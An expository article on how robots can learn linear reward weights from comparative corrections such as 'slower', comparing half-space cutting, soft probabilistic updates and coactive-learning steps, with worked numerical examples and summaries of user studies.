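# Learning reward weights from comparative corrections such as "slower" or "farther from the table"

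## Weighted rewards and the ambiguity of "slower"

In a comparative correction, a person asks a robot for more or less of some property than its last motion had, as in "slower", "a bit higher" or "farther from the table". People make these corrections easily, often without being able to say how fast or how high the robot should have gone. Many robots choose their motions using a numerical reward, and a correction is evidence about what that reward should be. The robot has to translate the correction into a change in the reward's weights, and researchers disagree about which change is right.

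### Rewards as weighted sums

Most of this work assumes a linear reward. A designer picks a few reward features, which are measured properties of a motion such as its speed or its distance from the table. Each gets a feature weight, a number that fixes how much, and with which sign, the feature counts. The reward of a motion ξ is then

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … = w · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) lists the motion's features, usually added up over its time steps, and w lists the weights.

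The form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from someone's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights gave the "relative weighting" of these wishes. They acknowledged that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights for driving well.

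Twenty-two years later, the weighted sum is still standard. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend it with an argument Ng and Russell made in 2000, that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient because any nonlinearity a task needs can be built into the features. People can also interpret a linear reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the same sum but treats spoken corrections as evidence of which features matter. When someone says "slower" to a robot that already measures speed, the main question is instead how much that feature should count.

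The robot does not know the right weights. It holds a current estimate, written ŵ, and plans the motion with the highest reward under it:

ξ_R = the motion ξ that maximises ŵ · Φ(ξ)

The person has true reward weights w*, watches the robot's motion and corrects it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm carries a mug too high above a table until somebody pushes the arm down. In the paper's model, the person knows w* and the robot does not, so the person has to intervene. After each push, the robot revises its estimate of w* and replans. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up for a simulated car and a robot arm, and lets the person make corrections by speaking as well as steering.

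Saying that a person "knows" w* is a simplification. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) assume only that the user can tell whether a given motion is the desired one. The user may be unable to write the weights down or demonstrate the ideal motion. Experimenters can't observe a participant's w* directly either. Bajcsy and colleagues expected each participant to have a different objective in mind, so they chose the "true" one themselves and showed people the behaviour to aim for. Abi Nader and colleagues did the same in their user studies. When such studies report how close the learned weights came to the true ones, the true weights are those the experimenters chose.

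### Only the proportions count

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales every motion's reward by that number, so the ranking of motions, including which is best, stays the same. A robot with weights (0.8, 0.6) behaves exactly like one with weights (8, 6). A negative multiplier reverses the ranking. Because only the direction of the weight vector matters, Shi and Knox treat the weights as a point on a sphere of radius 1. This leaves n − 1 quantities to learn for n weights, or a single angle when there are two features. For the same reason, Abi Nader and colleagues normalise both the learned and the true weights before measuring the error between them.

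Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited error-free comparisons between motions cannot reveal this overall scale, though comparisons with errors sometimes can. In a common model, people pick the worse of two motions more often when the two rewards are closer together. In its simplest version, a person for whom two motions differ by 0.04 picks the better one 51% of the time. If all the weights were a hundred times larger, the difference would be 4 and the person would pick the better one 98% of the time. Scale in this sense measures how consistently somebody chooses and does not affect which motion is best. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring scale from errors depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

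The scale of the weights also matters when part of the objective has no learned weight. Jin and colleagues allow a fixed penalty for ending far from the goal, alongside the weighted features. Doubling the learned weights then makes this penalty count for relatively less, which can change the robot's behaviour. They note that the penalty can be left out or given a learned weight, and in either case the scale is ambiguous again.

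### A robot that moves too fast

Take a robot with two features, speed and clearance from the table, each scaled so that 0 is the least and 1 the most it can manage. It cannot have the most of both. Its feasible motions satisfy

speed² + clearance² ≤ 1

which is a quarter of a disc. For a motion in this region the reward w · Φ can never exceed the length of w, and it reaches that length only when the features point in the same direction as the weights. So the best motion equals the weights divided by their length, as long as neither weight is negative.

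The robot currently estimates the user's weights as (0.8, 0.6), with speed first and clearance second. That vector has length 1, so the robot moves at speed 0.8 with clearance 0.6. The user's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the user would most prefer a motion with speed 0.6 and clearance 0.8. The user watches the robot and says "slower".

Under the user's own weights, the motion earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the 1 earned by the best motion. It seems odd that the user would ask for less speed, since a speed weight of 0.6 means they like speed.

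A linear reward for speed alone never favours a moderate speed, because a positive weight calls for full speed and a negative one for the slowest motion possible. A moderate speed can be best only because moving faster reduces clearance. At the edge of the feasible region, a small increase in speed reduces clearance by speed ÷ clearance times as much. At the robot's motion this ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. The user's weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for clearance, so at that rate each unit of speed adds 0.6 to the user's reward, while the lost clearance subtracts 1.33 × 0.8, or about 1.07. The user therefore prefers a slower motion. At speed 0.6 the ratio falls to 0.75, the gain and the loss both equal 0.6, and the user has no reason to go slower still. Under the robot's weights, the gain and the loss are already equal at speed 0.8. Both sets of weights favour speed, but the user's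 place more weight on clearance relative to speed.

Changing one feature of a motion usually changes others too, which Abi Nader and colleagues call feature coupling. In their arm task, keeping away from an obstacle often means moving away from the goal. They treat coupling as a nuisance because it obscures what a push was meant to change. Without coupling, however, a linear reward would favor only extreme feature values.

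Planning researchers call the motions along the curved edge Pareto-optimal. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives the usual definition, that no objective can improve without another getting worse. Each choice of weights picks out one such trade-off. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) also uses weights to encode the objectives' relative importance, but notes that a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the convex hull of the edge. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) illustrates this limitation with path length and distance from an obstacle, where some sensible compromises are not optimal under any choice of weights.

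The example avoids this problem because the quarter disc bulges outwards everywhere. Suppose the robot had only three motions, (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). With a positive weight on clearance, no speed weight would select the middle one, and lowering the speed weight far enough would take the robot straight from full speed to none. A person who wants a middling speed for its own sake, even if clearance required no loss of speed, has what is called a peaked feature, which is a separate difficulty.

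### Three things "slower" might assert

On hearing "slower", a listener could draw any of three conclusions, and they are easy to run together.

| Conclusion | In the example | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's speed weight is negative | It is 0.6 | No |
| The robot's speed weight is too high relative to its clearance weight | 0.8 to 0.6, where the user has 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |
| This motion should have been slower | Speed 0.8, where the user's best is 0.6 | Yes |

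If the robot gets the sign wrong and gives speed any negative weight, however small, while keeping a positive weight on clearance, its best motion becomes speed 0 with clearance 1. The user likes speed and values that motion at only 0.8, so the shortfall grows from 0.04 to 0.2. Slowing down doesn't help by itself. Cutting the speed to 0.6 and leaving clearance at 0.6 would have lowered the user's reward from 0.96 to 0.84. The slower motion is better only because the robot can use the room it gains to rise farther from the table, which adds 0.16 for clearance after the loss of 0.12 for speed. The user could therefore have said "farther from the table" just as truthfully.

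The words alone do not determine a weight's sign either. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a model on sentences that describe how one motion differs from another. They point out that "move faster" can correctly describe such a difference even when users want the robot to be slow. A comparative expresses a preference only when a person uses it to correct a motion, and the preference is then for a change to that motion.

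Calling the speed weight "too high" also requires a comparison with the clearance weight. Since scale is arbitrary, the user's weights could just as well be (6, 8). The user's speed weight would then be more than seven times the robot's 0.8, but the user would still say "slower" because the robot's ratio of speed weight to clearance weight is too high. The robot can correct this ratio by lowering the speed weight to 0.45 and leaving clearance at 0.6, or by leaving speed at 0.8 and raising the clearance weight to about 1.07. Both changes produce the motion the user wanted, although the second doesn't change the weight of the feature the user named.

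The conclusion about the motion concerns a feature's value, and it applies only to the scene in which the user spoke. If a low shelf is placed above the table, clearance becomes harder to achieve, and the feasible motions might satisfy speed² + 4 × clearance² ≤ 1. The user's weights have not changed, but the best speed under them is now 0.83, faster than the motion the user complained about. The highest possible reward under those weights is 0.72. A robot that had learned "keep to speed 0.6" would get 0.68, while one that had learned nothing and still planned with weights (0.8, 0.6) would move at 0.94 and get 0.70. The uncorrected robot is again too fast, so the correction to the proportions of the weights still applies in the new scene, although the particular speed does not.

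Existing classifications of feedback separate these conclusions, but comparative corrections don't fit neatly into them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a listener what to do, from descriptions, which give information about the reward. Its descriptions state the value of a single feature, as in "blue is worth −2", whereas "slower" gives no number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines corrective feedback as an improved version of a particular motion, and descriptive feedback as a judgment about features that is not tied to any one motion. A comparative correction resembles corrective feedback in referring to one motion and descriptive feedback in naming a feature.

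### Four readings

Researchers have built on four readings of a correction such as "slower". The first treats it as a half-space constraint, a linear inequality that rules out all weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Jin and colleagues treat directional corrections such as "go left" this way. The second moves the current estimate some distance towards weights that favour slower motions, much as Bajcsy and colleagues shift the weights after a push. The third, used by Yang and colleagues, takes the correction as a preference for an imagined better motion over the one the robot has shown. The fourth takes it as a request about this motion only and leaves the weights alone, which suits the setting of *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), where language corrections are given to robot policies that stay frozen.

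## A comparative as a cut through the possible weights

"Slower" gives a robot a direction but no amount. On the half-space reading, the robot keeps the weight vectors under which slowing down would improve the motion and discards the rest. It finds the right amount by trying new motions and hearing further corrections, as someone can find a hidden number by hearing only "higher" or "lower". The user never has to judge an amount, and a direction stays correct however close the robot is to the motion they want.

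### The inequality behind "slower"

The robot in the example moves at speed 0.8 with clearance 0.6, at the edge of what it can manage. If it slows down slightly and uses the room to rise, its features change in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so each 0.6 of speed it gives up buys 0.8 of clearance. A user who says "slower" presumably thinks this would be an improvement. Their reward must then rise in that direction:

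−0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ > 0

The user's true weights, (0.6, 0.8), give 0.28, which satisfies the inequality. The robot's estimate, (0.8, 0.6), gives exactly 0, so it lies on the boundary of the half-space. This happens because the robot's motion is already the best one under its own weights. A slower motion than the robot's is better under weights on one side of the boundary, and a faster one is better under weights on the other. If both weights are positive, the inequality means that the clearance weight is more than three quarters of the speed weight.

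A cruder robot might assume that speed falls and clearance stays the same, a feature difference of (−1, 0), and conclude that the speed weight is below 0. This rules out the true speed weight of 0.6. A second "slower" also adds no information, because it produces the same inequality as the first. A boundary through the current estimate moves whenever the estimate does, so the same word can add new information each time.

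### From a correction to a constraint

Jin and colleagues work this out for robots with realistic dynamics. Their robots minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which reverses the signs, and a correction is a change to the robot's controls at one moment, such as extra torque on a joint. They assume that the correction a satisfies

⟨−∇J(θ*), a⟩ > 0

Here θ* denotes the true weights, and ∇J(θ*) is the gradient of the user's true cost with respect to the controls, evaluated at the robot's current motion. The angle brackets denote a dot product. Under this assumption, the correction points within 90° of the direction in which the user's cost falls fastest. The correction's length doesn't affect the sign of the dot product, and at any imperfect motion half of all possible directions satisfy the assumption.

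Methods that use the size of a correction need more from the user, because the corrected motion itself has to be better than the original. In the example, a user who shows the robot a slower motion along the edge has to pick a speed between 0.8 and 0.35, since anything below 0.35 is worse than the original motion. Once the robot has slowed to 0.64, the user has to pick a speed between 0.64 and 0.56. So these corrections get harder to give as the robot improves. In a simulated pendulum task, Jin and colleagues found that an additive update, which moves the weights by an amount that depends on the correction's size, became unstable near the end when the corrections had size 0.00125. At 0.0008 it was stable but slow.

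Their first lemma turns the assumption into a constraint on the weights. A small change to the controls alters the robot's later states, and these alter its features. Because the cost is a weighted sum, the change in cost is the weighted sum of the changes in the features. The robot collects the feature changes in a vector h and the change in any fixed penalty in a number b. The true weights must then satisfy

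⟨h, θ*⟩ + b < 0

The robot can compute h and b from its own plan and the correction, without knowing θ*. The example has no fixed penalty, so b is 0, and h is (−0.6, 0.8) with its sign reversed.

The second lemma is that the boundary passes through the robot's current guess and that the true weights always remain in the region the robot keeps. The first part holds because the robot plans a motion that is optimal under its current weights, at least among nearby motions. The gradient of its cost is therefore zero at that motion, and a small change in any direction leaves the cost unchanged. The second part holds only if every correction satisfies the assumption and the initial region contained the true weights.

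### Choosing where to cut

The user's correction sets the angle of the boundary, but the robot decides where it goes by choosing which weights to try. A guess near the edge of the remaining region risks a cut that removes only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore choose a central guess. They fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region and use its centre, which a computer can find efficiently. For r weights, they give a bound under which a cut through this point leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, so after k corrections the remaining share is at most

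(1 − 1/r)^k

With five weights, this means each correction removes at least a fifth of the region, so ten corrections leave at most 11%. With two weights, the bound is slightly too optimistic. It says each correction removes at least half the region, and since the robot may have to keep either side, every cut would have to split the region exactly in half. But a cut through the centre of a triangular region, parallel to one side, can remove as little as 4/9.

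The example shows how such a search finds an amount from directions alone. Only the proportions of the weights matter, so an angle from the speed axis can represent them. The robot's estimate is at 36.9° and the user's weights are at 53.1°. Suppose the robot knows that neither weight is negative, so the angle must be between 0° and 90°. After each correction, it would try the middle of the remaining range.

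| Robot's guess | Its speed | User says | Angles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.9° | 0.80 | "slower" | 36.9° to 90° |
| 63.4° | 0.45 | "faster" | 36.9° to 63.4° |
| 50.2° | 0.64 | "slower" | 50.2° to 63.4° |

Three words have narrowed the range of possibilities from 90° to about 13°. The next guess is 56.8°, which gives a speed of 0.55 where the user wants 0.60. The robot has learned roughly how much slower to go because it overshot and the user said "faster". Each word is sure to shrink the range, but the guesses don't improve every time. The guess of 56.8° is slightly farther from the truth than 50.2° was.

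Overshooting can leave the user worse off than before the correction. If the user's weights had been at 40°, "slower" would still have been the right correction at 36.9°, but the user would have been nearly satisfied, with a shortfall below 0.002. The robot would still have jumped to 63.4°, raising the shortfall to 0.08. The user might well have said "a bit slower", but a robot that uses only the direction of a correction would have ignored "a bit".

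*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures cuts in bits. Removing half of the remaining possible weights gives one bit, and removing three quarters gives two. A robot that chooses its own questions can't expect more than one bit per answer, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the target can pick a comparison that removes more than half. In the paper's simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds.

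A person correcting a robot has less freedom than this teacher, because the cut has to pass through the robot's guess. Jin and colleagues discuss the centre of gravity as an alternative central point. A cut through it leaves at most 63% of the volume, however many weights there are. The same limit applies to the discarded side, so a correction removes between 37% and 63% of the volume, or at most 1.44 bits. Knowing the target therefore helps the user only a little. The centre of gravity takes more computation to find than the centre of the ellipsoid.

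The volume bound does not guarantee that the guess is close to the true weights. Jin and colleagues stop when the region's volume falls below that of a small cube, and treat half the cube's side as an indication of how close the guess is. But a strip 10 units long and 0.001 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1. The region can stay long in the direction of any feature the user never corrects. The worst-case number of corrections is also large, at 55 for their pendulum with four weights and 83 for an arm with five. In practice the robot's motion was right well before its weights were, and people stop correcting once they like the motion.

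### A study with keypresses

Jin and colleagues tested the method on 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college. The participants taught a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. The arm's cost had five features, built from powers of its joint angles and torques. Each participant played five rounds of each game with the cutting method and five with an additive update that used the size of corrections, without being told which was running.

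| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections in a successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections in a successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. With the cutting method, no participant failed a round before learning a game. With the other method, participants failed an average of 0.82 rounds on the arm and 0.24 on the quadrotor, although the quadrotor difference could have been due to chance.

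In one participant's round with the arm, the search started with the weight on the second joint's angle at 0, in a range from −3 to 3. The participant pressed "left" and the weight moved to −1.5, halfway to the limit. A second "left" moved it to about −2. One press of "down" then changed mainly the weight on the first joint's angle, and the arm reached the target.

The two methods in the study differed both in whether they used the size of a correction and in how they updated the weights. The study did not test an additive update with fixed-size steps, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from each difference. Size was also awkward to express, since it depended on how long a participant held down a key. The results are good evidence that cutting works with very few corrections, but weaker evidence that information about size is worthless.

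The corrections were keypresses rather than words such as "slower". Each key fully specified a direction in the robot's controls. The "up" key, for instance, applied an anticlockwise torque to the first joint. A word such as "slower" names a feature but leaves the robot to work out what else should change. Yang and colleagues interpret such a remark as a preference, which is also a linear inequality on the weights if the robot knows which improved motion the speaker has in mind.

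### When a correction is wrong

People sometimes press the wrong key or misjudge a motion. Suppose the user mistakenly says "faster" at 36.9°. The robot discards every angle above 36.9°, including the true one, and tries 18.4°, which is faster. When the user says "slower" twice, the robot tries 27.7° and then 32.3°. Repeating the correction moves the robot closer to 36.9° but never past it, and its speed never falls below 0.8.

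The usual remedy is to make the cut soft. The robot keeps a probability for every weight vector and assumes that people are more reliable when more is at stake:

P("slower") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(−0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)))

The sharpness is β, and a very large β brings back the hard cut. With β = 5, the true weights give "slower" a probability of 0.80 and "faster" 0.20. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses the same curve for choices between two motions, with the difference in reward inside the exponential, to allow for occasional user errors. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability that vector gives to the answer.

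Later answers can now correct for a mistaken "faster". The true angle is 53.1°, and a rival angle of 20.6° is equally far on the other side of the boundary. The mistake multiplies the rival's plausibility relative to the true angle by four. One correct "slower" about the same motion cancels this, and a second multiplies the true angle's plausibility relative to the rival by four.

The curve also shows the risk of hard cuts. With a sharpness of 5, the user answers correctly at the three motions in the table with probabilities of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.56, because the stakes fall as the robot gets closer. All three answers are right only 32% of the time, so a hard search would rule out the true weights in about two cases out of three. Most of these errors would lose little reward. If only the third answer is wrong and all later ones are right, the robot settles at 50.2°, where the user gets 0.999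 of the best possible reward. If the first answer is wrong, the robot settles at 36.9°, where the user gets 0.96 and has gained nothing from the corrections. Early mistakes matter most, and a misunderstood key or a poor view can cause them even when the stakes are high.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that, in general, a single false answer permanently removes the true reward from the remaining set. Their method keeps the cuts hard but decides each one by a vote over a batch of comparisons, usually ten. A candidate reward stays in the set if it disagrees with no more than an allowed share of the answers, so the true reward stays as long as the share of false answers is within that allowance. If the user in the example said "slower", "faster" and "slower" at 36.9°, a robot that allowed for one error in three would keep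 the angles above 36.9°.

They tested the method on simulated users and randomly reversed up to 30% of the answers. In a walking task where the true reward led to a score of 473, their method's score fell from 459 with no false answers to 417 with 30% false, while a standard preference-learning method's score fell from 444 to 277. The standard method belongs to a family that uses the logistic curve, so a soft likelihood does not guarantee robustness. The curve makes mistakes likely mainly in close calls, but these mistakes were random.

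In the main tests, however, Xie and colleagues set the allowance to the actual error rate, which a real robot would not know. In a test on the walking task with 20% false answers, an allowance of 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero hurt performance badly. A larger allowance discards fewer candidates per batch, so Xie and colleagues expect it to require more answers. A robot receiving unprompted corrections would have to collect several before it could apply the vote.

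### When no weights fit

Cutting also fails when the robot's initial range contains no weights that would satisfy the user. Suppose the user dislikes speed and has weights (−0.6, 0.8), at 126.9°. If the robot considers only angles from 0° to 90°, the user will say "slower" every time. The robot will try 63.4°, 76.7°, 83.4°, 86.7° and so on, approaching 90°.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this behaviour as a warning sign in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. Their robots use model predictive control (MPC), which keeps replanning a short stretch of motion ahead, and learn the weights of a safety limit instead of a reward. Each directional correction gives two linear inequalities. One comes from the direction, as before. The other comes from assuming that people intervene while the robot is still within the limit they have in mind, since correcting a car after a crash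 is pointless.

The robot again uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid, with the same bound of 1 − 1/r. If the initial range contains a set of acceptable weights of at least a given size, the robot will find some within a number of corrections it can calculate in advance. If the range contains none, the remaining region shrinks to zero volume on the range's outer boundary. So after the calculated number of corrections, the robot checks whether its guess lies very close to an original limit. If it does, the robot reports that probably no weights in the range fit. In a simulated pendulum task whose true weights lay outside the range, the guesses moved steadily towards the boundary and the robot stopped after seven corrections.

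This test detects a bad range, but it can miss a mistaken answer. After the mistaken "faster" in the example, the robot's guesses cluster against a limit at 36.9°. The mistake created that limit, which lies well inside the original range, so the test would not flag it. The test might also raise a false alarm if the user's true weights happened to lie near an original limit.

Such mistakes occurred in the user studies. Xie and colleagues had 15 participants use keypresses to steer a simulated drone through a gate and a simulated arm through a slot. Both games had a success rate of 89.3%, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. The same people then pushed a real arm to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections. The main cause of failure was a wrong cut following a human mistake, even though the method can average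 several corrections before it makes a cut. In one drone trial, a participant gave a false "up" correction at the start and could not correct the motion afterwards. Xie and colleagues suggest adding slack to the inequality or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work.

A softer approach is to judge each correction as it arrives. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates how well the robot's features can explain a push, and has the robot learn less from pushes they explain poorly. When people pushed an arm to keep a cup upright, a correction that its features explained poorly, a robot without this estimate wrongly changed the weight on distance from the table. The estimate reduced such unintended learning. This approach lets a robot respond to the first odd correction, but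 does not guarantee that it will eventually recognise a bad range.

### Why the user named speed

With only two features, there is one way to slow down along the edge, but with three there are many, so "slower" no longer determines a single inequality. Suppose the robot also measures smoothness, and it moves with speed 0.67, clearance 0.67 and smoothness 0.33 on the surface of a sphere. The user has weights of 0.6 for speed, 0 for clearance and 0.8 for smoothness. Their ideal speed is 0.6, so the robot should go slower. But if it takes the route along the surface that reduces speed fastest, it gains twice as much clearance as smoothness. The user doesn't care about clearance, and their reward goes down. A robot that assumed this route when it heard "slower" would rule out the true weights, even though the user's correction was accurate.

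This user would probably have said "smoother". Which feature a person chooses to mention is evidence in itself, and Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, provide a way to use it. They showed people two motions of a simulated car, asked which was better, and then asked which feature was "most responsible" for the preference. Their model of the second answer is

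P(feature f) ∝ exp(β · w_f · |difference in feature f|)

So people are most likely to name a feature that both differs a lot between the motions and has a large weight. For the robot's motion and the user's ideal one, the formula with a sharpness of 5 predicts that the user would name smoothness about three times in four and speed about one time in seven. A robot that used the formula would therefore treat "slower" as a sign that speed was probably the main problem, without ruling out other explanations.

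If weights can be negative, the formula gives the lowest probability to a feature the person strongly dislikes, even when that feature is the whole reason for the choice. Basu and colleagues used the absolute value of the product when they estimated β from people's answers, which avoids this problem. The robot can then learn from the answer how important a feature is, but it has to learn whether the person wants more or less of it from their choice between the two motions. "Slower" tells the robot both that speed matters and that the person wants less of it.

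In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type about a car with seven features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars. The robot learned one reward from plain comparisons and another from comparisons with feature questions. In new situations, participants preferred the motion based on the second reward 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also made more consistent comparisons when they had to name a feature, with an estimated sharpness of 5.65, against 1.6 when they didn't. This may be partly because the robot chose pairs of motions that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

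In simulations, letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning. Learning became much worse when the robot's model also predicted when people would give that answer, apparently because the prediction interfered with the choice of questions. The approach also depends on features that people can understand and name, such as speed and distance from the table. Many features that robots learn from raw sensor data are not like this.

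## A comparative as a step away from the current weights

A robot can act on "slower" without tracking which weights remain possible. It can lower its speed weight somewhat, plan a new motion and wait to hear whether the user is satisfied. This treats a correction as an instruction to move the current estimate of the weights, so the robot needs to store little more than that estimate. The idea comes from work in which people supplied a better result instead of describing one.

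### Learning from slight improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines, whose users often improve on a result without finding the best one. Someone who clicks only the second and fourth links has shown that a ranking with those two on top would have been better. In coactive learning, the system presents the option with the highest reward under its current weights, the user returns a better one, and the system adds the feature difference to its weights:

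ŵ_new = ŵ + Φ(improved) − Φ(shown)

In the example, the robot has weights (0.8, 0.6) and moves at speed 0.8 with clearance 0.6. Suppose the user guides it to speed 0.75 and clearance 0.66, which is also on the boundary of what the robot can achieve. Adding the feature difference (−0.05, 0.06) to the weights gives (0.75, 0.66). The robot's next motion then matches the user's exactly, but only because the weights and the features in this example both have length 1.

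The rule is a gradient step on a loss equal to the score of the robot's motion minus the score of the user's, both computed with the robot's weights. The loss is never negative, since the robot's motion always scores at least as high as the user's under those weights. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) use this loss in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* and note that its gradient with respect to the weights is Φ(shown) − Φ(improved). A step against the gradient gives the coactive update. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the rule in a similar way for robots.

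Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the shown option and the best one:

U(improved) − U(shown) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(shown)) − ξ

Here U is the user's true reward, and the slack ξ covers corrections that fall short of the fraction α or lower the reward. The user who chose speed 0.75 raised the reward from 0.960 to 0.979 out of a possible 1, so α is 0.48. "Informative" here refers to reward gained, whereas the bits in the previous section measured how many weight vectors a correction ruled out. The system never needs the value of α. In data from 16 students searching with Google, rankings rebuilt from their clicks were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

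Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the rule to two-armed robots doing household chores and grocery checkout. Users could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or move a single waypoint of the robot's trajectory. After each correction, the robot added the feature difference to its weights. Over 20 rounds of feedback, experts' ratings of the robot's top choice averaged 0.89 of the best available rating in the grocery tasks and 0.85 in the household tasks. A method that treated every correction as the ideal motion averaged 0.45 and 0.54, because it accumulated contradictory examples. In a small user study, five people trained the grocery robot on ten tasks, with about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task.

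### What low regret guarantees

Regret is the reward a user loses because the system did not choose the best option. Starting from weights of zero, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weights. The proof follows the dot product of the learned and true weights, which grows with each correction by exactly the improvement in the user's reward. The learned weights can't get long quickly, however. The shown motion already scored highest under them, so the feature difference never points in their direction, and their length stays below 2R√T. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, which limits the total improvement to 2R‖w*‖√T. Without slack, each improvement is at least α times the regret in that round, so the total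 regret has a limit too.

This guarantee tightens slowly. In the example, R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, and even if the user showed the ideal motion every time, the bound would take 2,500 rounds to fall to 0.04, which was the robot's shortfall before any correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, but their proof relies on a case that adds a new feature every round, which a robot with a handful of features would not face.

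Low regret also doesn't mean that the robot has found the user's weights. Suppose it can choose only among the three motions (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). The user, with weights (0.6, 0.8), likes the last one best. A robot with weights (0.1, 0.9) picks it every time, so it has no regret and receives no corrections, although its weights are 31° from the user's. Back on the quarter disc, the same weights would produce a speed of 0.11 and give the user 0.14 less reward than the best motion. Regret measures only the choices that came up, so the weights can be wrong in any way that didn't affect those choices. Jain and colleagues write that their score function converges to the user's hidden one, but their proof bounds only the regret.

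### When the person only speaks

A user who says "slower" supplies no improved motion, so the robot has to fill in the feature difference itself. The usual substitute is +1 or −1 for the named feature and 0 for the others, multiplied by a step size η. For "slower" this gives

speed weight ← speed weight − η

Treating the crude difference (−1, 0) as a constraint ruled out the true weights, but using it as a step only lowers the speed weight relative to the clearance weight, which is what this user needs.

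With more features, the step can still point the wrong way. For the user from the previous section who cares about speed and smoothness but not clearance, lowering the speed weight by 0.35 shifts most of the freed effort to clearance, and the user's reward falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Smaller steps also lower the reward, but by less.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses a more elaborate word-only update in a game where a learner collects coloured shapes. For a sentence such as "I think Yellow is bad", the program marks the named feature with a 1 and scores the sentence's sentiment, here −16. It then treats the score as a noisy measurement of the feature's weight. The steps shrink as evidence accumulates. With the paper's chosen variances, the first sentence about a feature moves its weight 98% of the way to the score, the second about half of the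 remaining distance, and the third about a third.

They recruited 148 people to teach three versions of the learner. The best version averaged 42.8% of the maximum score, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their scores. It treated a neutral mention of a feature as praise and lowered the weights of features the teacher left out. Without these two assumptions, the average was 34.7%. The researchers chose several of the numbers behind these updates by searching over possible values, because the words did not contain them. The method also suits judgments better than comparatives. If a robot scored "slower" as negative sentiment about speed, it would pull the speed weight below zero, which is the wrong sign for the user in the example.

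### How far to move

In the example, one step size is exactly right. With the clearance weight left at 0.6, the speed weight should fall by 0.35.

| Speed weight lowered by | New weights | Angle | Speed | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 36.9° | 0.80 | 0.960 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 45.0° | 0.71 | 0.990 |
| 0.35 | (0.45, 0.6) | 53.1° | 0.60 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | (0.2, 0.6) | 71.6° | 0.32 | 0.949 |
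| 0.8 | (0, 0.6) | 90.0° | 0 | 0.800 |

A step of 0.2 undershoots but still removes three quarters of the shortfall. A step of 0.6 overshoots and leaves the robot 18.4° from the user's weights, up from 16.3°. Any step smaller than about 0.57 leaves this user better off. But any step above 0.16 leaves a user with weights at 40° worse off, so a robot that hears only "slower" cannot choose a size that suits both users. Degree words such as "a bit" might supply the missing size.

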